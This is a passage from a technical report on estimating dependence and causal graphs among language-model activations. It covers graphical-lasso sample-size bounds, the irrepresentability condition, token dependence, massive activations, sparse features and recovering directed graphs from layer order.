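For 16,000 variables, d = 20 and θ_min = 0.05, this expression is about 7,700. The real requirement is much larger, because the constants depend on α, on the largest row sum of |Σ| and on the largest row sum of |(Γ_EE)⁻¹|. For neighbourhood selection, Ravikumar and colleagues derive a sample size of order (d + 1/θ_min²) log p. They suspected that the d² term in the graphical lasso's bound was an artefact of their proof. Their simulations support this, since the required sample size on star-shaped graphs with 200 nodes grew only a little faster than d. The simulations also support the log p factor, since the success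 curves for graphs of 64 to 375 nodes nearly coincided when plotted against n/log p.

### Where irrepresentability enters the proof

The proof uses a construction called the primal-dual witness, which minimises the same objective with the entries for all edges missing from the true graph fixed at zero. The solution, Θ̃, therefore has no false edges. The construction requires the true graph, so it can be used only in the proof. The proof must then show that the graphical lasso, which is not given the true graph, produces the same matrix.

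We check this by computing Z = (Θ̃⁻¹ − S)/λ for every pair. For a pair with no edge, the fitted and observed covariances may differ by at most λ, so the pair's entry in Z must lie between −1 and 1. If all these entries lie strictly inside that range, Θ̃ satisfies the optimality conditions of the full problem. The full problem has only one solution, so Θ̃ is that solution.

The penalty has shrunk the entries of Θ̃ on the true edges, so Θ̃ differs from Θ by some error Δ. A small change Δ in a precision matrix changes its inverse by about −ΣΔΣ, which becomes −ΓΔ when one writes the matrices as long lists. Leaving sampling noise aside, the optimality conditions on the true edges give

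Δ_E = −λ (Γ_EE)⁻¹ z,

where z lists the signs of the edges, with zeros for the diagonal. For the missing edges, the same change gives

Z_N = Γ_NE (Γ_EE)⁻¹ z.

The penalty λ cancels, as it does for the lasso, and irrepresentability keeps these entries below 1 − α. The sampling noise and the error of the linear approximation must together fit within the remaining margin α. The approximation error is at most a constant times d times the square of the largest entry of Δ. Since Δ is proportional to λ, this error stays small relative to λ only if λ is at most of order 1/d. Because λ is of order √(log p / n), the sample size n must be at least of order d² log p.

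Graczyk, Kołodziejek and colleagues (2025), in *From Graphical Lasso to Atomic Norms*, found a gap at this step. The published proof needs the sample size to grow with (1 + 8/α)⁴, while the theorem states (1 + 8/α)². For α = 0.1, the correction raises this factor from 6,561 to about 43 million. The required sample size still scales the same way with d and p, but it is much larger when the margin α is small.

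Graczyk and colleagues also prove a sharper bound. For a chain of 64 variables whose neighbours have a correlation of only 0.2, the corrected original theorem requires every estimated covariance to be within 0.000016 of the truth, while theirs allows an error of 0.0019. The typical error of a single estimated correlation is about 1/√n, so reaching the required accuracy for just one pair takes roughly 3.9 billion samples under the original theorem and 280,000 under theirs. They then added random errors directly to the true covariance matrices of four graphs with 25 variables. The smallest errors that caused a failure were about twice their theoretical limit, so the bound can't be improved much at the penalty their theorem prescribes.

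### Why the tails of the data matter

The logarithm of p in these sample sizes comes from the assumption of light tails. The proof needs all of the roughly p² estimated covariances to be accurate at once. For sub-Gaussian data, the probability that a particular one is off by more than δ falls exponentially with nδ², so a sample that grows with log p is enough. If only the moments of order 4m are bounded (the averages of x_i raised to the power 4m), Ravikumar and colleagues can show only that this probability falls as 1/(nδ²)^m. The factor log p in the sample size then becomes slightly more than p^(2/m):

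| Assumption | Factor in the sample size | Value for p = 16,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian | log p | 9.7 |
| Bounded 16th moments | Just over √p | 126 |
| Bounded 8th moments | Just over p | 16,000 |
| Bounded 4th moments | Just over p² | 256 million |

CLIME achieves an error of order √(log p / n) even with such polynomial tails, but Cai and colleagues assume that p is at most of order n^γ and that slightly more than 4γ + 4 moments are bounded. With γ = 1, the data need slightly more than eight bounded moments, and the sample size must still be at least proportional to p. Their result is therefore an improvement for data with many bounded moments, but it does not remove the need for light tails when only a few moments are bounded.

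### The star and the diamond

Ravikumar and colleagues compare the conditions on two graphs with four nodes. In the star, a hub H connects to three outer nodes. Every variable has variance 1, the hub has correlation ρ with each outer node, and two outer nodes s and t have correlation ρ², since they are related only through the hub. The best prediction of the product x_s x_t from the products on true edges is

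ρ x_s x_H + ρ x_t x_H − ρ² x_H².

The absolute coefficients add up to 2ρ + ρ², which is below 1 only if ρ is below 0.414. Neighbourhood selection has no such limit here, because the star has no cycles and the lasso's condition holds for every ρ below 1.

The graphical lasso can do slightly better than 0.414 suggests. Its penalty does not apply to the diagonal of Θ, so the coefficient on x_H² does not matter. Graczyk and colleagues use a condition that accounts for signs and drops such terms, which leaves 2ρ < 1. This limit of 0.5 is the same as for the chain, which is a star with two outer nodes.

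The diamond comes from earlier work by Meinshausen. Nodes 2 and 3 are independent, and nodes 1 and 4 each equal ρ times node 2 plus ρ times node 3 plus independent noise. The only missing edge is 1–4. Nodes 2 and 3 have an edge even though they are uncorrelated, because given the values of nodes 1 and 4, a high value of node 2 makes a high value of node 3 less likely.

For the missing edge, the absolute coefficients add up to 4ρ + 4ρ², which is below 1 only if ρ is below 0.207. Keeping the signs gives 4ρ + 2ρ², which is below 1 only if ρ is below −1 + √1.5, or about 0.225. According to Ravikumar and colleagues, Meinshausen had shown that the graphical lasso fails at any sample size when ρ is above this second limit, which they round to 0.23. That result applies to the small penalties used in the theory. At ρ = 0.23, just above the limit, a fixed penalty of 0.03 still gives the correct graph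 with unlimited data.

| Largest ρ that the condition allows | Star | Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Ravikumar and colleagues' condition | 0.414 | 0.207 |
| Graphical lasso, taking signs into account | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| Neighbourhood selection | 1 | 0.5 |

*Estimation of High-Dimensional Graphical Models Using Regularized Score Matching* (2015) also compares methods on the diamond, and places score matching between the graphical lasso and neighbourhood selection. Score matching fits a symmetric matrix without requiring it to be positive definite.

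The diamond could plausibly occur in a neural network, since it requires only two features that both feed the same two downstream features. Correlations of 0.23 are not especially strong either. *Inference in high-dimensional graphical models* (2018) describes the irrepresentability condition as often violated in practice. It obtains results for a weighted graphical lasso without that condition, but requires a stricter limit on the number of edges.

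### Versions with weaker conditions

The graphical lasso handles hubs particularly poorly, partly because it penalises the raw entries of Θ. These depend on the scale of each variable, so rescaling a variable can change the estimated graph. Carter and colleagues proposed penalising the partial correlations instead, and Bogdan, Chojecki and colleagues (2025) study this version in *Identifying Network Hubs with the Partial Correlation Graphical Lasso*.

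Their new irrepresentability condition depends only on the partial correlations. For a star with k outer nodes, the quantity that must stay below 1 is at most about 1.09/√k, so the condition holds for every star with at least two outer nodes. For the chain with correlations of 0.8, the quantity is 0.76, compared with 1.6 for the ordinary graphical lasso. They prove that if the condition fails and the penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the probability of recovering the correct signs is at most one half in the limit. The same bound applies to the ordinary graphical lasso when its own condition fails.

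The change makes the optimisation harder because the objective is no longer convex and can have several minima. For example, with two variables whose correlation is about 0.91 and a penalty of 1, a solution with an edge and one without fit equally well. Bogdan and colleagues show that all the solutions approach the truth as the sample grows and the penalty shrinks, but their recovery theorem assumes a fixed number of variables, so it does not cover a dictionary with more features than samples.

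They also applied the method to the expression of 124 genes in 210 people. With the same number of edges, its graph had four prominent hubs, while the ordinary graphical lasso's had one. Its graphs also scored better on a criterion that weighs likelihood against the number of edges, but there was no known network to compare them with.

### What the recovered graph represents

Even a perfect estimate gives only the dependence graph, which is undirected and can differ from the computational graph. In the diamond, the dependence graph has an edge between nodes 2 and 3 although neither is used to compute the other, and a more accurate estimate would only make that edge more certain.

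Friedman and colleagues ran into a related difficulty when they applied the graphical lasso to measurements of 11 proteins in 7,466 cells. Sachs and colleagues had earlier fitted a directed graph to the same data. One of the estimated graphs matched about half of the directed graph's edges and about half of its non-edges, which Friedman and colleagues called moderate agreement. Cross-validation didn't help them choose among the graphs because it favoured using no penalty.

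The theorem also assumes that Σ is the covariance matrix of all the variables in the network. If some are missing, a zero in the precision matrix of the measured variables means that two of them are independent given only the other measured variables, and the graph can have edges that are absent from the full network. *Robust Latent Variable Graphical Models* (2026) gives recovery conditions for this case, which reduce to those of Ravikumar and colleagues when no variables are missing.

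## Do the activations of real models meet the statistical conditions?

The graphical lasso theorem assumes enough independent samples, light tails, a sparse graph and correlations weak enough to satisfy the irrepresentability condition. Recorded activations can meet the first requirement much more easily than the others. Some violations only raise the number of samples needed, and a language model can produce a great many. Others change the covariance matrix, so even a perfect estimate of it gives the wrong graph.

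### The sample-size sum

Take p = 10,000 units and a graph with at most d = 20 non-zero entries in any row of the precision matrix. The expression d² log p is then about 3,700, which is fewer tokens than one long article contains. However, this expression leaves out the constants. Ravikumar and colleagues give them in Corollary 1 of their theorem. For sub-Gaussian variables with variance 1, it is sufficient that

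n > C d² (1 + 8/α)² (τ log p + log 4), where C = [48√2 (1 + 4σ²) max(K_Σ K_Γ, K_Σ³ K_Γ²)]².

Here α is the irrepresentability margin and σ measures the weight of the tails, with σ = 1 for a Gaussian variable. K_Σ is the largest row sum of absolute values in Σ, and K_Γ is the same quantity for (Γ_EE)⁻¹. The guarantee fails with probability at most 1/p^(τ−2), which is 1 in 10,000 for τ = 3. With α = 1/2 and both K constants equal to 1, the factors are:

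| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| C | 115,200 |
| d² | 400 |
| (1 + 8/α)² | 289 |
| τ log p + log 4 | 29 |
| Product | 3.9 × 10¹¹ |

The proved requirement is therefore 390 billion independent samples, about 100 million times the first figure. For comparison, Park and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, according to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026). Correcting the error that Graczyk and colleagues found in the published proof multiplies the requirement by another 289, to about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ samples.

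The proved constants are very loose. In one set of simulations on star-shaped graphs, Ravikumar and colleagues found that the estimation error fell at the predicted rate once n exceeded roughly 40 log p. For a star with 200 nodes and d = 20, that is about 210 samples, while Corollary 1 requires more than 40 billion even with the most favourable values of α and the K constants. The scaling is a better guide to the sample size needed than the bound, although the simulations used independent Gaussian data and at most 375 nodes.

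Strong correlations further raise the number of samples required. The bound grows with the sixth power of K_Σ and the fourth power of K_Γ. K_Σ equals 1 only if all the variables are uncorrelated, and then there are no edges to find. In a long chain whose neighbours correlate at only 0.2, K_Σ is 1.5, which alone multiplies the bound by 11. In the simulations on chains of 120 nodes, stronger correlations between neighbours also required more samples.

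### Tokens from one document are not independent samples

All of these figures count independent samples, but tokens from the same document are not independent, because they share a topic, an author and a language, and because the model's attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of each token's activations could be accounted for by those of the preceding tokens, using projections in two language models. A context of 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance. Any 500 vectors would account for some of it by chance, but the activations also showed clear correlations between tokens, and these changed with position in the text.

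If two unrelated Gaussian units each have a correlation of φᵏ with their own value k tokens earlier, estimating their covariance to a given accuracy takes (1 + φ²)/(1 − φ²) times as many tokens as it would with independent samples. This factor is 9.5 for φ = 0.9 and about 100 for φ = 0.99.

Some properties of a text, such as its language, hardly change within a document. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) ran models on 5,000 texts totalling about 19.5 million tokens. For a feature that responds to the language of the text, the effective sample size is closer to 5,000 than to 19.5 million.

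Estimation is still possible under this kind of dependence, but it converges more slowly. Shu and Nan (2014), in *Estimation of Large Covariance and Precision Matrices from Temporally Dependent Observations*, prove that the graphical lasso and CLIME still converge when the dependence between observations decays slowly. *Covariance and precision matrix estimation for high-dimensional time series* (2014) also derives convergence rates for covariances that drift smoothly over time. A researcher can avoid most of the problem by taking one token from each document, but this requires running the model on many more documents.

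### Pooling different contexts

Activations from independent documents can still have different covariance matrices. If a researcher pools tokens from several contexts, the pooled covariance is the average covariance within the contexts plus the covariance of the context means. The second term can create edges that exist in none of the contexts.

Suppose half of the tokens come from computer code and half from prose. Two features are independent within each half, with variance 1, but both have mean 1 in code and mean −1 in prose. In the pooled data, each has variance 2 and their covariance is 1, so their correlation is 0.5. If p features all shift this way, every pair has a correlation of 0.5 and a partial correlation of 1/p. The pooled graph therefore joins every feature to every other, although the separate graphs for code and prose have no edges. For 10,000 features, each false partial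 correlation is only 0.0001, too small to detect individually in most samples, but the precision matrix is no longer sparse.

Pooling can also hide real edges. If two features correlate at 0.5 in code and −0.5 in prose, with the same means and variances in both, their correlation in an equal mix of the two is zero.

More tokens from the same mixture make these wrong answers more precise. Separating code from prose would fix the first example, but Lubana and colleagues' results suggest that contexts are hard to separate completely. They found that the intrinsic dimension of the activations, roughly the number of independent ways they vary, rises steadily with position in the text, so a covariance matrix that pools the tenth token with the thousandth already mixes different contexts.

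### Massive activations

A few coordinates of a transformer's hidden state can be hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. Researchers commonly call a coordinate a massive activation if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is more than 1,000 times the median for the same token. Chen and colleagues found massive activations in 20 of the 24 models in their main comparison. The largest value they recorded for Gemma 3 27B was 696,320, on a token whose median was about 31, while the largest for Qwen3.5-0.8B was 122. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, had peaks 14 to 23 times smaller than those of comparable dense models.

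These values are finite, so the activations are bounded and therefore sub-Gaussian. The logarithmic scaling still applies in principle, but σ can be very large. For example, a coordinate might be zero except for one spike of fixed size in each 3,900-token document. After rescaling to variance 1, its smallest valid σ² is about 236, which multiplies the bound in Corollary 1 by about 36,000.

Such spikes also create strong correlations. Suppose two coordinates are independent with variance 1, except that both reach 1,000 on one token in 4,000. Their correlation over all tokens is 0.996. Rescaling each coordinate to unit variance does not change this correlation.

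The spikes are predictable. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes them as concentrated at a single token position and largely unchanged across inputs. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that once a massive activation forms, the hidden state containing it keeps nearly the same size and direction in later layers and on different inputs. Researchers can therefore drop that token position and lose little information about how the other units interact. In the example, dropping it reduces the correlation from 0.996 to zero. Developers may also be able to prevent the problem, since Park and colleagues trained their 1.4-billion-parameter model without the usual outliers by choosing a different optimiser.

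### Effective rank and correlation strength

Outliers partly explain why activations can seem to occupy very few dimensions. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that 2 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance of the residual stream after block 3. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) finds the same pattern in models with large activations. In the middle layers of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, one or two principal components (the directions of greatest variance) account for 50% to 90% of the variance. In Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2 7B, whose activations reach only 30 to 40, it takes hundreds of components.

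The high-variance directions matter surprisingly little to the model's output, and much of the computation depends on hundreds of low-variance directions. *Variance Is Not Importance* reports that keeping only the top 64 dimensions, which hold about 99% of the variance, raised GPT-2's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) to 524. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) gives a perplexity of 29.3 for the intact GPT-2 small. It also reports that pushing the activations along the top eight variance directions moved the output about a fifth as much as pushing them along random directions.

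Large differences in scale between coordinates are a problem for the graphical lasso, which allows an error of up to λ in each covariance. Without rescaling, a penalty large enough to control the sampling noise in the outliers can eliminate structure among the small coordinates. Rescaling removes these differences, but low-variance combinations of correlated coordinates remain.

Some components have low rank for other reasons. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) finds that 39.1% of the dimensions of an attention layer's output are enough to recover 99% of its contribution to the model's predictions, compared with 95.3% for MLP outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream. About a quarter of the singular values of the attention outputs are below 1% of the largest. Variance is proportional to the square of the singular value, so these directions have less than one ten-thousandth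 of the variance of the strongest. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) also reports low-rank attention activations in every layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Its measure of rank is the total variance divided by the variance of the largest direction, which a single outlier can make low.

Correlations between layers are strong because each layer only adds an update to the residual stream. If all the updates were uncorrelated and equally large, a coordinate's values after 20 and 21 layers would have a correlation of √(20/21), or about 0.98. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) compared 16 language models with this kind of reference, in which the updates are orthogonal. Fifteen of the 16 measurements fell below it, largely because the updates of different layers are correlated. A graph that includes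 the residual stream at several layers therefore contains many nearly identical variables, which leave very little margin in the lasso's irrepresentability condition.

### Rare features

Using SAE features instead of raw coordinates avoids some of the problems with outliers but makes the data sparse. If two independent features each fire on 0.1% of tokens, they fire together on one token in a million. The largest dictionaries of McDougall and colleagues have 1 million features with about 100 active at a time, so the average feature fires on 0.01% of tokens. Two independent features firing at that rate would fire together on one token in 100 million.

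In small samples, coincidences produce false correlations. In 10,000 tokens, a feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens fires about 10 times. Two such features that are independent have about a 1% chance of firing together at least once, and a single joint firing gives an estimated correlation of about 0.1. Among 16,000 such features, this would happen to about 1.3 million pairs. For independent Gaussian variables, a correlation of 0.1 in a sample of this size would be ten standard deviations from zero, so we would expect no pairs to reach it. In Corollary 1, an on-or-off feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens has σ² of about 72, which raises the bound by a factor of about 3,400.

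It is especially difficult to detect that one rare feature suppresses another. Even if the two never fire together, their correlation is only about −0.001. Independent features would be expected to fire together only once in 1 million tokens, so seeing no joint firings is weak evidence of suppression. After 5 million tokens, the chance of seeing none by luck is below 1%, but a search over millions of pairs needs much stronger evidence. More text solves this problem if it contains the relevant features often enough. A researcher can also select documents in which a rare feature is common, but this changes the mixture of contexts and therefore the covariance matrix.

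### On/off variables and the precision matrix

The theorem of Ravikumar and colleagues also covers sub-Gaussian data that are not Gaussian, but for such data a zero in the inverse covariance matrix may not mean that two variables are conditionally independent given the rest.

Loh and Wainwright (2013), in *Structure Estimation for Discrete Graphical Models*, worked out when they do for variables with a limited set of values. In the simplest case, the Ising model, each unit x_s is 0 or 1, and the probability of a pattern is proportional to

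exp(Σ_s θ_s x_s + Σ_st θ_st x_s x_t),

where the second sum runs over the edges. Two units without an edge are independent given all the others. Loh and Wainwright prove that the precision matrix has zeros for all the missing edges if the graph is a tree. The same is true of some other graphs that one can split into fully connected groups overlapping in single units.

The simplest graph outside this class is a cycle of four units, 1–2–3–4–1, in which the pairs 1–3 and 2–4 have no edge. In Loh and Wainwright's example, with θ_s = 0.1 and θ_st = 2, every entry of the precision matrix is non-zero. The error can be small or large, depending on the parameters:

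| θ_s | θ_st | Share of inputs on which a unit is on | Partial correlation, true edge | Partial correlation, missing edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 98% | 0.105 | 0.003 |
| −7 | 5.5 | 0.4% | 0.37 | 0.13 |

In the first row, the false edges have a partial correlation of only 0.003, so a moderate sample would probably miss them and give the right graph. With a much larger sample, they would appear in the graph. The second row is closer to a set of rare features with strong links, and its false edges are about a third as strong as the true ones.

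Adding products of variables to the list fixes part of this problem. With x_1x_3 as a fifth variable, the new precision matrix correctly has a zero for the pair 2–4, although the entry for 1–3 remains non-zero. In general, a researcher must add products for the groups of units that separate different parts of the graph, and choosing them requires knowing the graph. Loh and Wainwright also give a version that requires only an upper limit on the number of neighbours, in which each unit is regressed on all products of up to that many others. With 10,000 units, a limit of two neighbours gives about 50 million pairwise products, and a limit of 20 is infeasible.

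For milder departures from the Gaussian case, a simpler remedy is to transform each variable separately. This works for the nonparanormal family, introduced by Liu and colleagues and described by Loh and Wainwright, in which each variable becomes Gaussian after its own increasing transformation. A zero in the precision matrix of the transformed variables then means that the two corresponding variables are conditionally independent given the rest. The method could help with skewed but continuous activations, but not with a feature that is exactly zero on 99.9% of tokens, because an increasing transformation maps all those zeros to the same number.

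### How dense the graph is

The value d = 20 in the sample-size calculation is an assumption. Even if each unit has only 20 inputs, the dependence graph can be much denser, because units that feed the same downstream unit usually become neighbours. Suppose every unit has 20 inputs and feeds 20 others, without overlap. Each unit then has 20 neighbours upstream, 20 downstream and up to 380 that share a target with it. With 420 neighbours, d² log p rises from 3,700 to about 1.6 million. Collecting that many tokens is still feasible, but a denser graph also makes the irrepresentability condition less likely to hold.

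Dettling, Drton and Kolar (2022), in *On the Lasso for Graphical Continuous Lyapunov Models*, measured this effect in a related model. Their variables influence one another continuously over time, with random noise, and each sample is a snapshot of a separate run after it has settled into equilibrium. A matrix M contains the direct influences, and the covariance matrix Σ of the snapshots satisfies the Lyapunov equation

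MΣ + ΣMᵀ + C = 0,

where C describes the noise and is known. The method looks for a sparse M that nearly solves this equation, using a lasso penalty. It has its own irrepresentability condition.

For each graph with up to four nodes in their main experiment, Dettling and colleagues drew 1 million random stable matrices M and counted how many met the condition. The share tended to fall as they added edges, though not at every step. Among graphs with three edges, the share was highest when three nodes with no edges between them each had an edge to the fourth. For graphs with directed cycles of three or more nodes, the condition held so rarely that they needed extensive computation to find one example for each graph.

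They also compared a path of five nodes with the cycle formed by joining its ends. The method recovered the path perfectly from 100,000 samples but never recovered the cycle perfectly, even with the exact covariance matrix. A transformer's calculation for a given text has no cycles, so the results for acyclic graphs are more relevant. Those graphs had at most six links, and even within that range the condition held less often as the number of links grew.

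## Can covariances show which unit feeds which?

A circuit is a directed graph, but the graphical lasso returns an undirected one. The difference matters when predicting what happens if a unit is switched off. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) describes two genes that have the same strong correlation with a trait. Disabling gene A weakens the trait because A causes it, while disabling gene B has no effect because B only shares a cause with the trait. Telling such cases apart requires further assumptions or outside knowledge. For AI models, the most useful outside knowledge is the order of the layers.

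### The linear structural equation model

A linear structural equation model writes each variable as a weighted sum of its direct inputs plus an error:

X_k = Σ_{j<k} B_jk X_j + ε_k.

The units are numbered so that each comes after its inputs. B_jk is the weight from unit j to unit k, and the errors are independent with positive variances σ_k². Drawing an arrow from j to k wherever B_jk is nonzero gives a directed acyclic graph (DAG), which has no loops because every arrow leads to a higher-numbered unit.

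The precision matrix follows in two steps. In matrix form the model is (I − B)ᵀX = ε. The errors have a diagonal covariance matrix Ω, so (I − B)ᵀΣ(I − B) = Ω, and inverting both sides gives

Θ = (I − B) Ω⁻¹ (I − B)ᵀ.

For a pair with j < k, multiplying this out yields

Θ_jk = −B_jk/σ_k² + Σ_{ℓ>k} B_jℓ B_kℓ/σ_ℓ².

The first term is the direct connection from j to k. The sum runs over all later units ℓ and is non-zero only if at least one of them receives input from both j and k. Loh and Bühlmann (2013), in *High-dimensional learning of linear causal networks via inverse covariance estimation*, conclude that Θ_jk is zero whenever neither unit feeds the other and they have no common target. This holds for any error distribution. The precision matrix therefore describes the moral graph, formed from the DAG by joining every pair of units with a common target and removing the arrowheads.

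The two terms can also cancel. Suppose A feeds B, both feed C, and all three weights and all the error variances are 1. Then Θ_AB = −1 + 1 = 0, and the real connection from A to B is missing from the graph. Loh and Bühlmann assume that this cancellation does not happen, and its probability is zero if the weights are drawn independently from a continuous distribution. Trained weights are not drawn that way. A later layer could learn to offset something that an earlier layer wrote to the residual stream, so near-cancellations may be more common in a trained model than in a random one.

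### Why inputs to the same unit become neighbours

Let A and B be independent with variance 1, and let C = A + B + noise, where the noise has variance s². The formula gives Θ_AB = 1/s² and Θ_AA = Θ_BB = 1 + 1/s², so the partial correlation of A and B given C is

−1/(1 + s²).

The partial correlation of A and B is negative for the same reason as in the diamond. Once C is known, a higher A usually means a lower B. The partial correlation of A and C, which are connected, is 1/√(1 + s²).

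| Noise variance s² | A and C (real connection) | A and B (no connection) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.32 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | −0.99 |

In this example, the size of the false partial correlation is always the square of the real one. When the noise is large, a threshold can separate the two. When A and B almost completely determine C, as one would expect of units in a neural network, they are about equally strong. (With no noise at all, the precision matrix does not exist.)

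The number of false edges grows quickly with the number of inputs. If 768 units, the width of GPT-2's residual stream, all feed one target, the moral graph has 768 real edges and 768 × 767/2 = 294,528 false edges among the inputs. Because it joins every pair of inputs, it contains no information about how they relate to one another.

These edges can be individually weak. With independent inputs, equal weights and noise that accounts for half of the target's variance, each false partial correlation is only −0.0013, compared with 0.036 for each real connection. A moderate sample would miss the false edges, but a sample of several million would start to detect them. If noise accounts for 1% of the variance, the figures are −0.11 and 0.34, and a few thousand samples are enough to detect both kinds of edge. (With fewer samples than the 769 variables, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse.)

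### Markov equivalence

The covariance matrix contains more information than the zeros of its inverse. In the example, A and B have zero covariance but a non-zero partial correlation given C. If A and B are each linked only to C, and no effects cancel, both arrows must point into C, because any other arrangement would make A and B correlated and their partial correlation given C zero.

Covariances don't reveal the direction of either link in the chain A → B → C, because the reversed chain implies the same single independence, between A and C given B. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent, and *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) gave a graphical criterion for recognising them. As stated in *An Algorithm for Deciding if a Set of Observed Independencies* (2013), two DAGs are equivalent if and only if they have the same links, ignoring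 direction, and the same v-structures. A v-structure is a pair of arrows into one unit from two units that are not linked to each other, as in A → C ← B.

The number of equivalent graphs varies widely. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) reports that a chain of p units without v-structures has p equivalent versions. If every pair of units is linked, any ordering of the units is possible, so ten units have 10!, or about 3.6 million, versions. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (2025) reports that small graphs have fewer than four versions on average, but that for many kinds of sparse random graph the expected number grows roughly exponentially as the density of edges falls. Sparsity can therefore leave more link directions undetermined, even though it makes the links easier to find.

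Even this partial answer depends on faithfulness, the assumption that no independence is a coincidence. Since covariances show only linear relations, Kugler and colleagues define a version for them, covariance-faithfulness, under which a partial correlation is zero exactly when the shape of the graph requires it. Peters and Bühlmann (2012), in *Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances*, simulated a violation with three variables:

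X1 = N1, X2 = −X1 + N2, X3 = X1 + X2 + N3.

In one example, X1 affects X3 both directly and through X2, and the two effects cancel. Two standard algorithms returned X1 → X2 ← X3 in all 100 runs of 500 samples each, and this graph is not even Markov equivalent to the true one.

### Assumptions about the errors

In the same experiment, a third method found the correct DAG every time. It assumes that all the errors have the same variance, and Peters and Bühlmann prove that this makes the whole DAG of a linear Gaussian model identifiable. For example, suppose that A feeds B with a weight of 0.8 and both errors have variance 1, so that B has variance 1.64. A model in which B feeds A can produce the same covariances only if the error variances are 1.64 for B and 0.61 for A, and the assumption rules this model out because they are unequal. The assumption can't settle the direction of the chain from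 the start of the report, because the chain's error variances are 1, 0.36 and 0.36 in both directions.

Loh and Bühlmann extend this result to non-Gaussian errors and to unequal variances whose ratios are known. Their method first estimates the precision matrix, for instance with the graphical lasso, and takes its non-zero entries as the moral graph. It then searches the DAGs compatible with that graph for the one with the lowest score

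Σ_k (average squared error in predicting X_k from its inputs) / σ_k².

With the correct variances and unlimited data, the true model's score equals the number of variables, and every model missing a true arrow scores higher. Finding the moral graph first can greatly reduce computation when that graph is close to a tree. If all the units in a layer feed the same target, the moral graph joins every pair and rules out no arrows.

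Assuming the wrong error variances can reverse an arrow. In one of Loh and Bühlmann's examples, X2 = −X1/2 + ε2, and the error variances are 1 and 1/4. If the researcher treats them as equal, the true direction scores 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and the reverse scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the method, which picks the lower score, chooses the reverse. With the correct variances, the scores are 2 and 2.5. Loh and Bühlmann prove that some error in the variances is harmless, but the margin they guarantee is small. If the best wrong graph scores 0.5 above the true one, the assumed variances may be off by a relative factor of up to 1.25 in a network of two units, but only 1.00005 in one of 10,000. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Peters and Bühlmann found their own method fairly robust to unequal variances in simulations with 10 variables.

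All of these results depend on the scale of the variables. That is a problem for SAE features because their scale is partly a matter of convention. Doubling a feature's activation and halving its decoder weights leaves the reconstruction unchanged. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) found that scale also explains much of the success of some well-known algorithms on simulated data. In a typical simulation, each variable inherits variance from its causes and adds its own, so variance tends to rise along the arrows. In their simulations, on average more than 94% of directed paths led from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. Sorting the variables by variance and regressing each one on those before it performed as well as two leading algorithms, NOTEARS and GOLEM.

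The advantage disappeared when Reisach and colleagues rescaled every variable to unit variance. In real measurements of proteins in cells, only 57% of paths ran from lower to higher variance, compared with 50% expected by chance. *Composable Causality* (2026) reports a similar result for simulated time series. Sorting by variance scored 0.93 out of 1 on the raw data and 0.81 after rescaling, compared with 0.79 for a random order. A good result on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method can find the direction of connections between activations.

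Non-Gaussian errors can reveal direction at any scale, but this requires more information than covariances contain. For example, if B = A + e, where A and e are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, then regressing B on A leaves e, which is independent of A. Regressing A on B leaves (A − e)/2, which is uncorrelated with B but depends on it, being 0 when B is ±2 and ±1 when B is 0, so only the regression in the true direction leaves a residual independent of the predictor. If A and e were Gaussian with equal variances, A + e and A − e would be independent, and the two directions would look the same.

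The linear non-Gaussian acyclic model (LiNGAM) generalises this idea to many variables. *DirectLiNGAM* (Shimizu, Inazumi and colleagues, 2011) describes a method that finds a variable independent of the residuals from regressing each other variable on it. The method places this variable first in the order, subtracts its effect from the others and repeats. With unlimited data, it recovers the full DAG without assuming faithfulness, provided that the relations are linear, the errors are continuous, independent and non-Gaussian, and no common cause is missing.

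Kugler and colleagues found that DirectLiNGAM fails when the errors are close to Gaussian, and they know of no theory for how many samples it needs as the errors become more Gaussian. On chains of 50 variables, it was more accurate than a method based only on covariances, which found the right links but had to guess their directions. On random graphs where covariances leave few directions undetermined, it was less accurate than the covariance method, even though its assumptions held. SAE features are far from Gaussian because they are zero on most tokens, but DirectLiNGAM also assumes linearity and independent errors, which are much harder to defend in a transformer.

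### Regression on earlier layers

Loh and Bühlmann consider it unrealistic to know the order of the variables except in special cases. A feedforward network is one of those cases, since later layers never feed earlier ones as the model processes a given text. Kugler and colleagues argue that the usual practice of ignoring the order is contrived for data with known time points.

Shojaie and Michailidis (2009), in *Penalized Likelihood Methods for Estimation of Sparse High Dimensional Directed Acyclic Graphs*, show that if the order of the variables is known, the problem reduces to separate lasso regressions, one for each variable on those before it. The amount of computation grows with the number of samples times the square of the number of variables, as it does for the covariance matrix itself. Yin and colleagues use the layer order in this way to look for circuits in language models.

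Knowing the order also removes the false edges between inputs. In the A, B, C example, the false edge between A and B appears only because the precision matrix relates them with C held fixed. If C comes later in the order, the regression for B uses only A, and the coefficient is zero. Regressing C on A and B then gives the true weights of 1 and 1. For the same reason, all 294,528 false edges among the 768 inputs disappear, as does the edge between nodes 2 and 3 in the diamond.

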